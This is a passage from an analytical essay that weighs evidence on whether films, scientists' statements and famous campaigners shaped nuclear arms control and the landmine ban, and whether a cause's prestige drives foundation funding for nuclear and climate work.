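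Clinton had other reasons to worry. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Clinton signed a directive on terrorism that year. United Nations inspectors were in a dispute with Iraq over its weapons, and a former leader of the Soviet germ weapons programme was speaking about it publicly. The novel may have led Clinton to call the April meeting, or he may simply have been reading it while the government prepared a response to these events. Determining which would require records of who proposed the spending and when.

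Both presidents asked a factual question, and specialists already had an answer and a proposal. The measures cost little and met far less opposition than a change in nuclear strategy would have. Acting on the message that activists saw in *The Day After* would have meant abandoning a central policy. These differences may explain why the two less famous examples are easier to connect to a decision.

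Such stories are also easy to select after the fact. Reagan watched several hundred films as president, and on the afternoon that ABC showed *The Day After*, he noted that he had watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood*. Two or three apparent successes, even counting a later one involving Joe Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film, are therefore very weak evidence of how often fiction influences a president.

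### *Oppenheimer* and *A House of Dynamite*

*Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's 2023 film about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, seems at first to have quickly influenced Congress. A 1990 law compensated some people made ill by American nuclear tests and uranium mining, but it left out New Mexicans who lived near the site of the first test, in 1945, which is the climax of the film. On 27 July 2023, six days after the film's release, the Senate voted 61 to 37 to extend compensation to them and others.

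The proposal was much older than the film. Families in New Mexico had campaigned for years, and Senator Ben Ray Luján had repeatedly introduced bills on their behalf. The 2023 amendment also had a powerful Republican sponsor, Josh Hawley of Missouri, who was concerned about radioactive waste around St. Louis. Journalists had published an investigation of that waste earlier that month. Campaigners did use the film to get news coverage, pointing out that it never mentions the people living downwind of the test.

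Any momentum the film created wasn't enough to pass the law. Congressional negotiators removed the amendment in December 2023 after objections to its cost. The Senate approved a new version in March 2024, by 69 votes to 30, but the House of Representatives never voted on it, and the existing programme expired that June. Congress revived and expanded compensation in July 2025, as part of President Donald Trump's large tax and spending law. By then the film was two years old, and Hawley's bargaining is a much more obvious explanation for the revival. The film may have helped the families reach reporters in 2023, but showing that it changed votes would require evidence from senators or their staff.

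The clearest official response to Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film *A House of Dynamite* was an internal Missile Defense Agency memo rebutting it. The film follows American officials in the minutes after somebody launches a nuclear missile at Chicago. Interceptors fail to stop it, and a character puts their chance of success at 61 percent. In the memo, which Bloomberg reported on that October, the agency objected that its interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. That claim leaves out earlier failures, and intercepting a missile is easier in a planned test than in a surprise attack.

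The memo shows that officials noticed the film and worried about its influence, but not that anyone reconsidered missile defence. Finding out whether viewers reconsidered it would require surveys like those of 1983, preferably starting before the publicity. The agency also chose to dispute the film's technical details. Hopkins had advised conservatives in 1983 to avoid that kind of argument because it would distract from their case for deterrence.

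## Have scientists' statements and famous campaigners helped to bring about arms control?

*The Day After* gave its viewers no particular policy to demand. Scientists and campaigners have usually proposed one, such as an end to nuclear tests or a ban on landmines, and governments have sometimes later signed a treaty much like the one they asked for. But governments also had their own reasons to sign, so a campaign may have done very little to bring about the treaty that followed it.

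### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories called on governments to renounce war, a far broader demand than a test ban, and on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The meetings began in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and gave American and Soviet scientists a regular private channel.

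Other campaigners concentrated on testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had just helped to found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Its first newspaper advertisement, in November 1957, carried the names of 48 prominent Americans.

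The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *Looking Back* that public concern, which these groups helped to create, was a key factor in the test moratorium that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in October 1958. According to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned President Dwight Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses". This warning is better evidence of the effect of public concern than a memoir would be, because Dulles gave it before the decision was made.

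The moratorium collapsed in 1961. Cousins then became a go-between, in a series of steps that Wittner traces partly through Cousins's memoir and letters:

- In November 1962 President John F. Kennedy asked Cousins, who was about to visit Moscow on behalf of the pope, to tell the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that he wanted a test ban.
- Khrushchev met Cousins for more than three hours in December, and five days later sent Kennedy a long letter with proposals for a ban.
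- The talks then stalled over how many inspections a year each side would allow. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Cousins went back in April 1963, and after six hours Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as "an honest misunderstanding".
- Cousins urged Kennedy to make a speech about peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June, announcing new talks in Moscow and a halt to American tests in the atmosphere.

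Negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Cousins then directed the public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The best rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the pressure that had led the Soviets to put missiles in Cuba also led them to accept a ban that exempted underground tests, after refusing one for five years. The dates support this argument, because the United States and Britain had already proposed such a ban in August 1962 and it was the Soviet position that changed after the crisis. American petitions can't easily explain that change. Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which was preparing its own first test, probably mattered too.

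The crisis doesn't explain why the two leaders chose a test ban, though. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, reports that Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as "Atoms for Peace". Protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that talks would have to put testing first. When Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to reduce the risk of war, they could return to a subject their governments had already been negotiating for four years.

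Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling most of the credit for pushing the president toward the test ban treaty, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. Wiesner had favoured a ban himself and may have given his allies too much credit. Kennedy also needed less pushing than this suggests, since he already saw a test ban as a first step to disarmament, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

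The manifesto's own contribution is much harder to find. Scientists at a Pugwash conference in 1962 proposed monitoring underground tests with sealed automatic stations, and Khrushchev offered to accept three. The final treaty didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need the stations.

Testing moved underground after 1963. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* observes that public pressure for a complete ban faded once fallout was no longer a major worry. The 1963 treaty is still in force, but the comprehensive ban signed in 1996 has never taken effect. Arms Control Association's *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference* (2026) notes that President Donald Trump threatened in October 2025 to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis", and that American officials later accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020.

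### The freeze and the physicians

Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, proposed the nuclear freeze in 1980. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to demand disarmament. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and no government adopted the proposal.

In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner credits movements like this one with preventing nuclear war, as well as influencing a few treaties. This claim is very hard to test because mutual deterrence would also explain why nobody used the weapons, and we have no Cold War without protesters for comparison.

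In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) makes a narrower claim with better evidence. Knopf set out to explain when the United States was willing to enter talks on strategic arms during the Cold War. In a statistical analysis of several possible causes, Knopf found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. However, there were few such decisions, and protest tends to grow when relations with Moscow are bad, and bad relations may themselves give a president reason to negotiate. The result therefore needs support from the history of particular decisions.

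Knopf's case studies provide some evidence that campaigners can help to bring about arms control. Ronald Reagan's administration meant to put off new talks until it had finished a huge modernisation of the American arsenal. Under pressure from the freeze movement, it agreed to meet the Soviets earlier than planned and hurried to work out its own proposals. Protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, but they could help a sympathetic president win the Senate's approval at the end. Knopf took part in the freeze protests as a student, but he also reports that the movement failed to get its own proposal adopted, which a partisan would be unlikely to do.

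The timing of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports accounts that centre on Mikhail Gorbachev. The freeze movement peaked in 1982 and 1983, and the treaty came only after Gorbachev had taken power. He agreed to destroy more missiles than the Americans did, let inspectors into Soviet bases, and dropped his demand that the United States first accept limits on missile defence. American protest can't directly account for any of this. But the treaty largely followed Reagan's 1981 offer, which came weeks after enormous demonstrations in Western Europe, and Knopf argued in a separate article that European protest helped to bring the treaty about. So protest may have influenced what Reagan offered, while Gorbachev determined when the Soviets accepted it.

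Campaigners may have influenced Gorbachev too, since some had access to Soviet leaders. Two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Russian Yevgeny Chazov, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980, and Chazov treated Soviet leaders. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista concludes that such transnational contacts at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute sceptical of disarmament, objects that activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. That is a fair point about marches, but it applies less to campaigners who had access to leaders.

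Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, as Lown had been urging, and in 1986 his government let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site. The United States went on testing, and the Soviets resumed in 1987. The physicians had reached only the Soviet government, and the moratorium needed both countries to take part. The missile treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

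### Nuclear winter

The astronomer Carl Sagan tried to reach both governments and the public with a new finding. In 1971 a spacecraft had observed a dust storm covering Mars. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the atmosphere but cooled the ground. Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could do the same on Earth. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lowered temperatures to −25°C, so survivors far from any target could starve.

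Sagan published this in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, on 30 October 1983, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. According to Powell, a public relations firm promoted a scientific conference held the next day, recruited artists to illustrate the theory and arranged a satellite link with scientists in Moscow. A box in *Parade* advised readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell finds this remedy strikingly small compared with the danger. The publicity, like *The Day After* three weeks later, doesn't seem to have made Americans think nuclear war more likely.

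The nuclear winter theory changed what experts and officials argued about. It implied that an attack could ruin the attacker's own country even if nobody fired back. Sagan suggested that a war with as few as 500 to 2,000 warheads might set off the cooling. The world had more than 50,000, so staying below even 2,000 would have meant eliminating at least 96 percent of them. Congress required the Pentagon to report on nuclear winter, and Reagan mentioned it in a newspaper interview in February 1985.

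In its report the next month, the Pentagon accepted that the effect was possible but concluded that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which were already American policy. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a more detailed model that showed much milder cooling. They rejected the idea of a known threshold, which was the scientific basis for Sagan's figure.

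There is somewhat more evidence of influence in Moscow. Soviet scientists ran their own climate model and reached conclusions similar to Sagan's. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. But he was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, when he also had the Chernobyl accident and a failing economy to think about. The world's stock of warheads began to fall after 1986, but no known record shows that either government made a particular cut because of nuclear winter.

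### Princess Diana and landmines

In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked beside a minefield in Angola in body armour and called for a worldwide ban on antipersonnel landmines. By December, 122 countries had signed a treaty banning them. The HALO Trust, the mine clearance charity that took her there, published *The walk that changed the world*, in which its chief executive says she transformed the public's view of mines from a military weapon to a humanitarian issue.

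Much of the work was done before she arrived. A coalition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, had been working since 1992. The G8 Research Centre's *Compliance Study* records that Britain announced its support for a total ban in April 1996. In October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, which began what diplomats called the Ottawa Process. On 10 December the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 0 to urge countries to pursue a ban, according to a White House progress report (1997).

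The Ottawa Process was already three months old when Princess Diana went to Angola, and Austria had drafted a treaty text. This contradicts one of the larger claims made for her. In *Reflecting on Princess Diana's life-saving legacy*, the former head of the mine clearance charity MAG says he believes she was largely responsible for influencing the launch of the process.

Governments still had to agree on where to negotiate. Walkling (1997), in *U.S. Favors CD Negotiations To Achieve Ban on Landmines*, reports that the United States chose the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 17 January, the week of Diana's visit, and that Britain also preferred it. Russia and China refused to join the Ottawa Process but belonged to the Geneva conference, so a treaty negotiated there could in theory have included more countries. But any member could block a decision, as India had just done with the comprehensive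 test ban, which made a quick treaty very unlikely.

| Period | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Supports a total ban in principle | Supports a global ban, with an exception for Korea |
| January 1997 | Prefers talks in Geneva | Chooses talks in Geneva |
| May to August 1997 | New government joins the Ottawa Process | Joins the Ottawa Process |
| September to December 1997 | Signs the treaty | Refuses to sign |

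Britain changed its policy after the Labour Party won the May 1997 election. Within three weeks of taking office, Labour banned the trade in mines, promised to destroy British stocks by 2005 and joined the Ottawa Process. *New UK Landmines Policy* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) quotes the foreign secretary, Robin Cook, describing this as an election pledge. Labour already had a policy against mines when Diana went to Angola. *Di hits political minefield* (Smithers and Bowcott, 1997) reported during her visit that critics accused her of backing Labour's policy over the government's.

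The Conservatives later played down the change. In the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Landmines Bill* (1998), Michael Howard called Labour's first landmine policy and his own party's "virtually indistinguishable". His claim was reasonable on stocks and exports, but joining the Ottawa Process was a real difference, because the Geneva conference never produced a landmine treaty.

The United States joined the negotiations in August. By then almost a hundred governments had promised to sign a treaty that year, so the Americans risked having no say in it. Diana died in Paris on 31 August, the day before the final conference opened in Oslo, and her death put landmines in the news around the world while delegates were negotiating. It may have made some of them less willing to weaken the text, but we would need the delegates' own records to show that. Her death did not persuade the Americans.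 *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (Garamone, 1997) reports that they asked for a nine-year transition and for exemptions that would cover their mines in Korea. When the other countries refused, President Bill Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign.

Diana's clearest effect was on the speed of British ratification. Howard complained that the government had done almost nothing for months after signing in December 1997, and had not sent instructions to the officials who draft bills until 9 June 1998. The House of Commons passed the bill on 10 July, and Britain ratified on 31 July. According to a BBC text reprinted by Macau Daily Times, Prime Minister Tony Blair had promised to ratify in time for the anniversary of Diana's death. The anniversary was not the only deadline, because ministers also wanted Britain to be among the 40 countries whose ratification would bring the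 treaty into force. Cook told the House that members would know of Diana's contribution "from their postbags", which suggests that constituents had been writing to them about it.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists 162 countries as bound by the Mine Ban Treaty as of November 2026. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, although the treaty doesn't permit this, and is using mines against the Russian invasion. The United States also reversed its policy against using antipersonnel mines outside Korea in a December 2025 Pentagon memo, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

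Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) put the toll at more than 25,000 a year. His figure was an estimate, while the recent one is a count of recorded casualties, so the true fall may be smaller but is probably still large.

### Four retired officials and the Prague speech

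On 4 January 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article calling for a world free of nuclear weapons. Activists had been saying the same for sixty years, but this article was written by two Republican former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger; a Democratic former defence secretary, William Perry; and Sam Nunn, a Democrat who had chaired the Senate's armed services committee. Kissinger had made his name in the 1950s with a book on how to fight a limited nuclear war.

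The article is the clearest example of influence through prestige among these campaigns. It contained little that specialists didn't know, and at least one author, Shultz, had not changed his mind, since he had supported Reagan's discussion of abolition with Gorbachev in 1986. But it changed who was willing to support abolition in public. A second article, in January 2008, listed more than a dozen other former senior officials as supporters, and retired ministers in Britain and Germany published similar appeals. Both main US presidential candidates endorsed the goal that year.

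In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, adding that this might not happen in his lifetime and that the country would keep a deterrent until it did. The article probably made the speech less risky, because opponents who called the goal naive would also have been calling Kissinger naive. Obama's interest in the subject predated the article, since he had written about the freeze movement as a student in 1983 and worked on securing old Soviet weapons as a senator.

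The main result of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons was New START, a modest 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. A similar treaty was likely anyway, since an earlier one was about to expire, along with its inspections. Famous supporters probably helped more with ratification, which takes two-thirds of the Senate. Kissinger, Shultz and three other Republican former secretaries of state argued for the treaty in the *Washington Post* that December, and 13 Republicans joined the Democrats to approve it by 71 votes to 26. But military leaders had also endorsed it, and the administration had promised more than $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons facilities.

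Obama never got a Senate vote on the comprehensive test ban, which both the article and the Prague speech had supported. Retired Republicans could make the ban more respectable, but sitting senators had to approve it. *Brakeman or booster?*, which compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, offers a reason why it stalled. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, combined with other conditions, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War.

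New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. The president of the UN General Assembly said that strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972 (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026).

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which grew out of the physicians' movement, copied much of its strategy from the landmine campaign. Friendly governments, including Norway, Mexico and Austria, hosted meetings in 2013 and 2014 where diplomats heard what a nuclear war would do to people. The UN General Assembly then voted to negotiate a ban, under rules that gave no country a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the treaty. Its members promise not to develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and not to allow other countries to station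 them on their territory (United Nations, *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*).

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) had admired supporters, such as Archbishop Desmond Tutu and the Dalai Lama, and more than 3,000 scientists signed an open letter in favour of negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. But the letter reached the conference in March 2017, after the UN General Assembly had voted to hold the negotiations. The simplest explanation for the treaty is that many countries without nuclear weapons had lost patience with the slow pace of disarmament and had enough votes to act. ICAN helped to organise them, but nobody has shown that its famous supporters changed a government's vote.

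Knopf notes that the treaty's supporters knew no nuclear-armed country would join it. They hoped it would strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons over time. He suggests that the meetings beforehand might have done more than the treaty to reduce the risk of war, at least in the short run, by informing diplomats about the consequences of war, though he calls this speculation.

In December 2026, 75 countries belonged to the treaty, and all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted its first review conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. ICAN's Melissa Parke said that the conference had still influenced the nuclear-armed countries. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France expanded compensation for test victims that week.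 Neither measure affects the weapons themselves, and the timing alone is weak evidence of the conference's influence because victims in both countries had been campaigning for decades.

### Narrow demands, allies and open talks

| Campaign | Demand | Allies in government | Negotiation | What famous names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Narrow | Kennedy | Under way since 1958 | A trusted go-between |
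| Freeze, 1980s | Simple but sweeping | Members of Congress | Opened earlier under pressure | Pressure at home, contacts in Moscow |
| Landmines, 1997 | Narrow | Canada, then Britain | Under way since 1996 | Publicity, faster British ratification |
| Abolition, 2007 | Distant goal with practical steps | Obama | Old treaty about to expire | Political cover, help in the Senate |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Total ban | Only countries without the weapons | Open to all, with no veto | Little that anyone has documented |

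The campaigns against nuclear testing and landmines came closest to getting what they asked for. Both had a narrow demand, sympathetic governments and a negotiation already in progress. The campaign to ban nuclear weapons also had an open negotiation, but the governments that would have to give something up did not take part. This pattern comes from only five campaigns, all well known.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have historically served several purposes at once, including disarmament, a stable balance of power and national advantage, a point campaigners tend to overlook. The test ban ended the fallout that people were protesting against and also made it harder for new countries to develop the bomb. A treaty that only its campaigners want is much more likely to end up like the nuclear ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

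Famous people were most useful to these campaigns when they could reach or reassure someone in power. Millions of people saw pictures of Diana in Angola, but the pictures' clearest effect was an earlier date for a British bill that both parties supported. Cousins had two long conversations with Khrushchev, and Wittner can trace their effects through the letters and speeches that followed. Part of the contrast comes from the records, because the effects of a private meeting are easier to trace than those of a change in public mood. Cousins also owed some of his standing to the movement he led, so his access can't be separated entirely from the protests.

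An arms control campaign can fail even when it has a narrow demand, a finished treaty text and strong support. The campaign for a comprehensive nuclear test ban had all three. President Clinton and large majorities in American opinion polls supported the treaty, but in October 1999 it got 48 of the 67 Senate votes it needed.

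## Does money follow when a cause gains or loses prestige?

Campaigns for treaties and climate laws can last decades, and their staff must be paid. Much of the money comes from a few large foundations, which may find a cause easier to support once it has prestige. But foundations also pay for the experts and publicity that make a cause respectable, so money and prestige can rise together regardless of which came first.

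### Why standing might attract money

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the term "symbolic capital" for honour and recognition that people can convert into other advantages, including money. A rich donor does the reverse, exchanging money for honour, and the amount of honour depends on the cause. Giving a million dollars to a famous hospital will usually impress the donor's friends more than giving it to research on accidental nuclear war. Bourdieu also argued that standing earned in one field, such as television, may count for little in another, such as science.

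The economist William Harbaugh studied in 1998 whether donors pay for recognition. If a charity lists everyone who gave between $500 and $999 together, a $900 gift brings no more recognition than a $500 one. Gifts to a law school did cluster at the bottom of the published ranges, but round numbers attract gifts anyway. The study also concerns recognition for donors rather than the prestige of causes.

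Donors may also copy one another to save effort. A foundation with expert staff has presumably checked a charity before supporting it. In a field experiment, Dean Karlan and John List found that a matching grant raised more when the charity named the Gates Foundation as the source. A prize offers similar reassurance, since a committee has examined the winner and a cautious grant officer can cite the award to justify a grant.

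Small donors get little public recognition for a $50 gift, so for them a famous name probably serves mainly as a sign that a charity is sound. Foundation staff have to defend their choices to a board, which gives them more reason to care how a cause looks. Governments answer to voters and allies, and they spend far more. The nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to ICAN figures in AFP's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high* (2026). *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, or roughly a dollar for every $2,500 spent on the arsenals.

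### Nuclear funding from Ford to MacArthur

The evidence on prestige and funding is mostly correlational. It can sometimes show which came first, but not what donors would have given otherwise.

Some of the money came well before the mass alarm of the 1980s. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on arms control, and Harvard got the largest share. The foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean and national security adviser to Kennedy, made the programme a personal priority. The applicants already had the standing that mattered to him, so they didn't need a film or petition to win his support.

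Prestige may also have helped to start Ploughshares, a fund for work against nuclear weapons, in a San Francisco living room in 1981. In Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), a founder recalls that the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Owen Chamberlain said nuclear weapons were the one problem that could destroy civilisation. After a silence, the group agreed, and "we had a foundation". This is a fundraising organisation's account of its own origins, but in it a prestigious scientist's concern about a cause leads to a new fund for it.

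The largest rise came between 1982 and 1984, when foundation grants for preventing war grew by more than 200 percent, to $52 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves*. The 1982 total must have been below about $17 million. *The Day After* and Sagan's nuclear winter campaign both came during this period, but the newspaper attributed the surge largely to the Reagan administration's early talk of "limited" nuclear war. A figure for 1983 would help show how much of the rise came before the film.

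Foundation officials wanted to fund work on nuclear arms without taking on the peace movement's reputation. They avoided words like "disarmament" and "peace", and an official at the Sloan Foundation told The Christian Science Monitor, "We don't consider ourselves part of the peace movement." Almost three-quarters of the money went to think tanks and similar work. Some funders then began to pay for publicity too, and in these cases the money came before the news coverage. The Carnegie Corporation, a large New York foundation, supported a magazine that explained nuclear research to the public, and the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago paid for two correspondents at National Public Radio.

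When the Cold War ended, funding for peace and security fell without any scandal or loss of respect. The simplest explanation is that the danger seemed to have passed. Pasic's *Foundations in Security* cites a survey which found that peace and security grants declined while total foundation giving rose, though some money may have moved to newer ideas of security, such as protecting the environment. The director of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, says in The Nation's *You Never Give Me Your Money* that the share of the institute's income from peace and security funders fell from over half in the early 1980s to under 10 percent.

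| Period | Foundation giving | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Under $17 million | Preventing war |
| 1984 | $52 million | Preventing war |
| 2014–2020 | About $47 million a year | Nuclear issues |
| 2021 | $27 million | Nuclear issues, possibly incomplete |

$52 million in 1984 was worth roughly $120 million in 2017 dollars. The 1984 figure covers a broader category, but funding probably still fell a lot in real terms.

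MacArthur provided about $15 million of the $47 million a year. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. Press reports said an outside evaluation had found little prospect of reaching the programme's main goal, which concerned the material used to make nuclear weapons. MacArthur therefore seems to have left because it doubted its grants would succeed, not because it doubted the cause was respectable. Toma, who led an association of peace and security funders, expected the field to lose experts and influence, although a new programme at Longview Philanthropy would replace much of the money.

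Attention then rose sharply. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats, and *Oppenheimer* drew large cinema audiences in July 2023. The MacArthur Foundation still ended its programme that December. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* had counted roughly $550 million in grants since the 1980s. Similarly, during Donald Trump's first term, foundations committed over $700 million to counter what they considered the main threats from his presidency, but there was no large initiative on war and peace, as The Nation reported.

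Recent totals for nuclear funding are unreliable. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, but Carnegie Corporation puts the 2018 total at $37 million. Multiyear grants and late reports from foundations could explain part of the gap. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* reports that MacArthur provided nearly 60 percent of the 2021 money. If both 2021 figures are right, everyone else gave only about $11 million that year, compared with an average of about $32 million in the years before, so the decline would have begun before MacArthur left.

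New money has since arrived on a small scale. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview and others launched a joint fund of up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). The fund received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded $5.4 million, although Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* counted over $68 million in promising proposals. Carnegie separately gave $8.2 million to 20 organisations in January 2026.

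### Climate funding before and after Bezos

American foundations raised their climate grants from $100 million in 2000 to $850 million in 2008, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Increase Support for Climate-Change Prevention* (2009). Gore's film came out in 2006 and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, so the timing looks like strong evidence that publicity had an effect. Osuri's *Charities Warm to Climate* instead reports a rise from $240 million to $897 million in 2008 alone.

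Most of that jump was one decision. The Hewlett Foundation gave $549 million in 2008, including a single payment of $500 million to start ClimateWorks, an organisation that funds climate projects. All the other foundations together increased their giving by 45 percent. Their total for the year before must have been

(897 − 549) / 1.45 = $240 million,

which is exactly the published total for 2007. Unless Hewlett gave almost nothing in 2007, the earlier figure leaves it out, and the apparent tripling compares two different groups of funders. The 45 percent rise is a better measure of how donors in general responded.

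Gore's publicity may have contributed to that rise, but a 2007 report, *Design to Win*, could also explain Hewlett's grant. The Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics* credits the report with giving philanthropists their first credible plan for cutting emissions. Hewlett was one of several foundations that had paid for it, and it appeared about two months before the Nobel announcement. The film could still have influenced their decision to commission the report.

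Despite a gift of $500 million, ClimateWorks was at first unable to attract other funders. This finding comes from a case study of its early years, which Hewlett and another founder commissioned, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*. If foundations imitate respected funders, the gift should have brought in others, but rival foundations may have thought that a cause with so much money didn't need theirs.

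ClimateWorks now publishes yearly estimates of how much foundations worldwide give to reduce climate change. The table combines figures from *Funding trends 2021* (Desanlis, Matsumae and colleagues, 2021), *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) and *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026).

| Year | Foundation giving | Publicity and major gifts |
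|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.9 billion | Paris conference, papal encyclical |
| 2019 | $1.7 billion | School strikes at their height |
| 2020 | $2.3 billion | Jeff Bezos pledges $10 billion |
| 2021 | $3.4 billion | *Don't Look Up* released in December |
| 2022 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2023 | $4.8 billion | |
| 2024 | $6.0 billion | |

Giving accelerated after the school strikes, but some of the increase was already planned. In September 2018, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years at a climate summit in California. Thunberg's strike was then a few weeks old and hardly known outside Sweden. A booming stock market also made foundations and billionaires richer in 2020 and 2021, which would have raised giving to many causes.

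Bezos, the founder of Amazon, promised $10 billion in February 2020, and his Bezos Earth Fund awarded $791 million that year. ClimateWorks' first estimate of climate giving for 2020 left out the fund's grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Less Than 2 Percent of Global Giving Goes to Curb Climate Change*. The first estimate for 2021 was $3.1 billion, about $0.9 billion (40 percent) more than the year before. The fund gave $519 million in 2021, according to the Chronicle's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion*. Bezos's share of the increase depends on whether the 2020 figure used for comparison included the fund. If it still left the fund out, he accounted for nearly 60 percent of the increase. If it included all $791 million, his giving fell and other funders produced the whole increase.

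Prestige may have mattered to Bezos in the way Bourdieu described. Amazon employees had publicly criticised the company's record on climate and walked out in September 2019, on the day of a global school strike. A huge gift was one way for Bezos to repair his reputation. If that was his motive, publicity was a cause of the pledge, but the timing alone can't establish that it was.

Pledges can also make a surge in funding look larger than it is. Inside Philanthropy's *Climate Funding Surged Last Year Thanks to Pledges from Billionaires* (2022) reported nearly $16 billion in pledges for 2021, almost five times what foundations gave that year. The pledges were so much larger because donors had spread most of them over several years.

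Individual donors gave less to climate causes in 2022, while foundations gave 12 percent more, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023). *Don't Look Up* had reached an enormous audience that winter, so the attention doesn't seem to have increased individual giving. But estimates of individual giving are rough, and share prices fell in 2022. The film might have prompted thousands of small gifts that were outweighed by a few cautious billionaires giving less.

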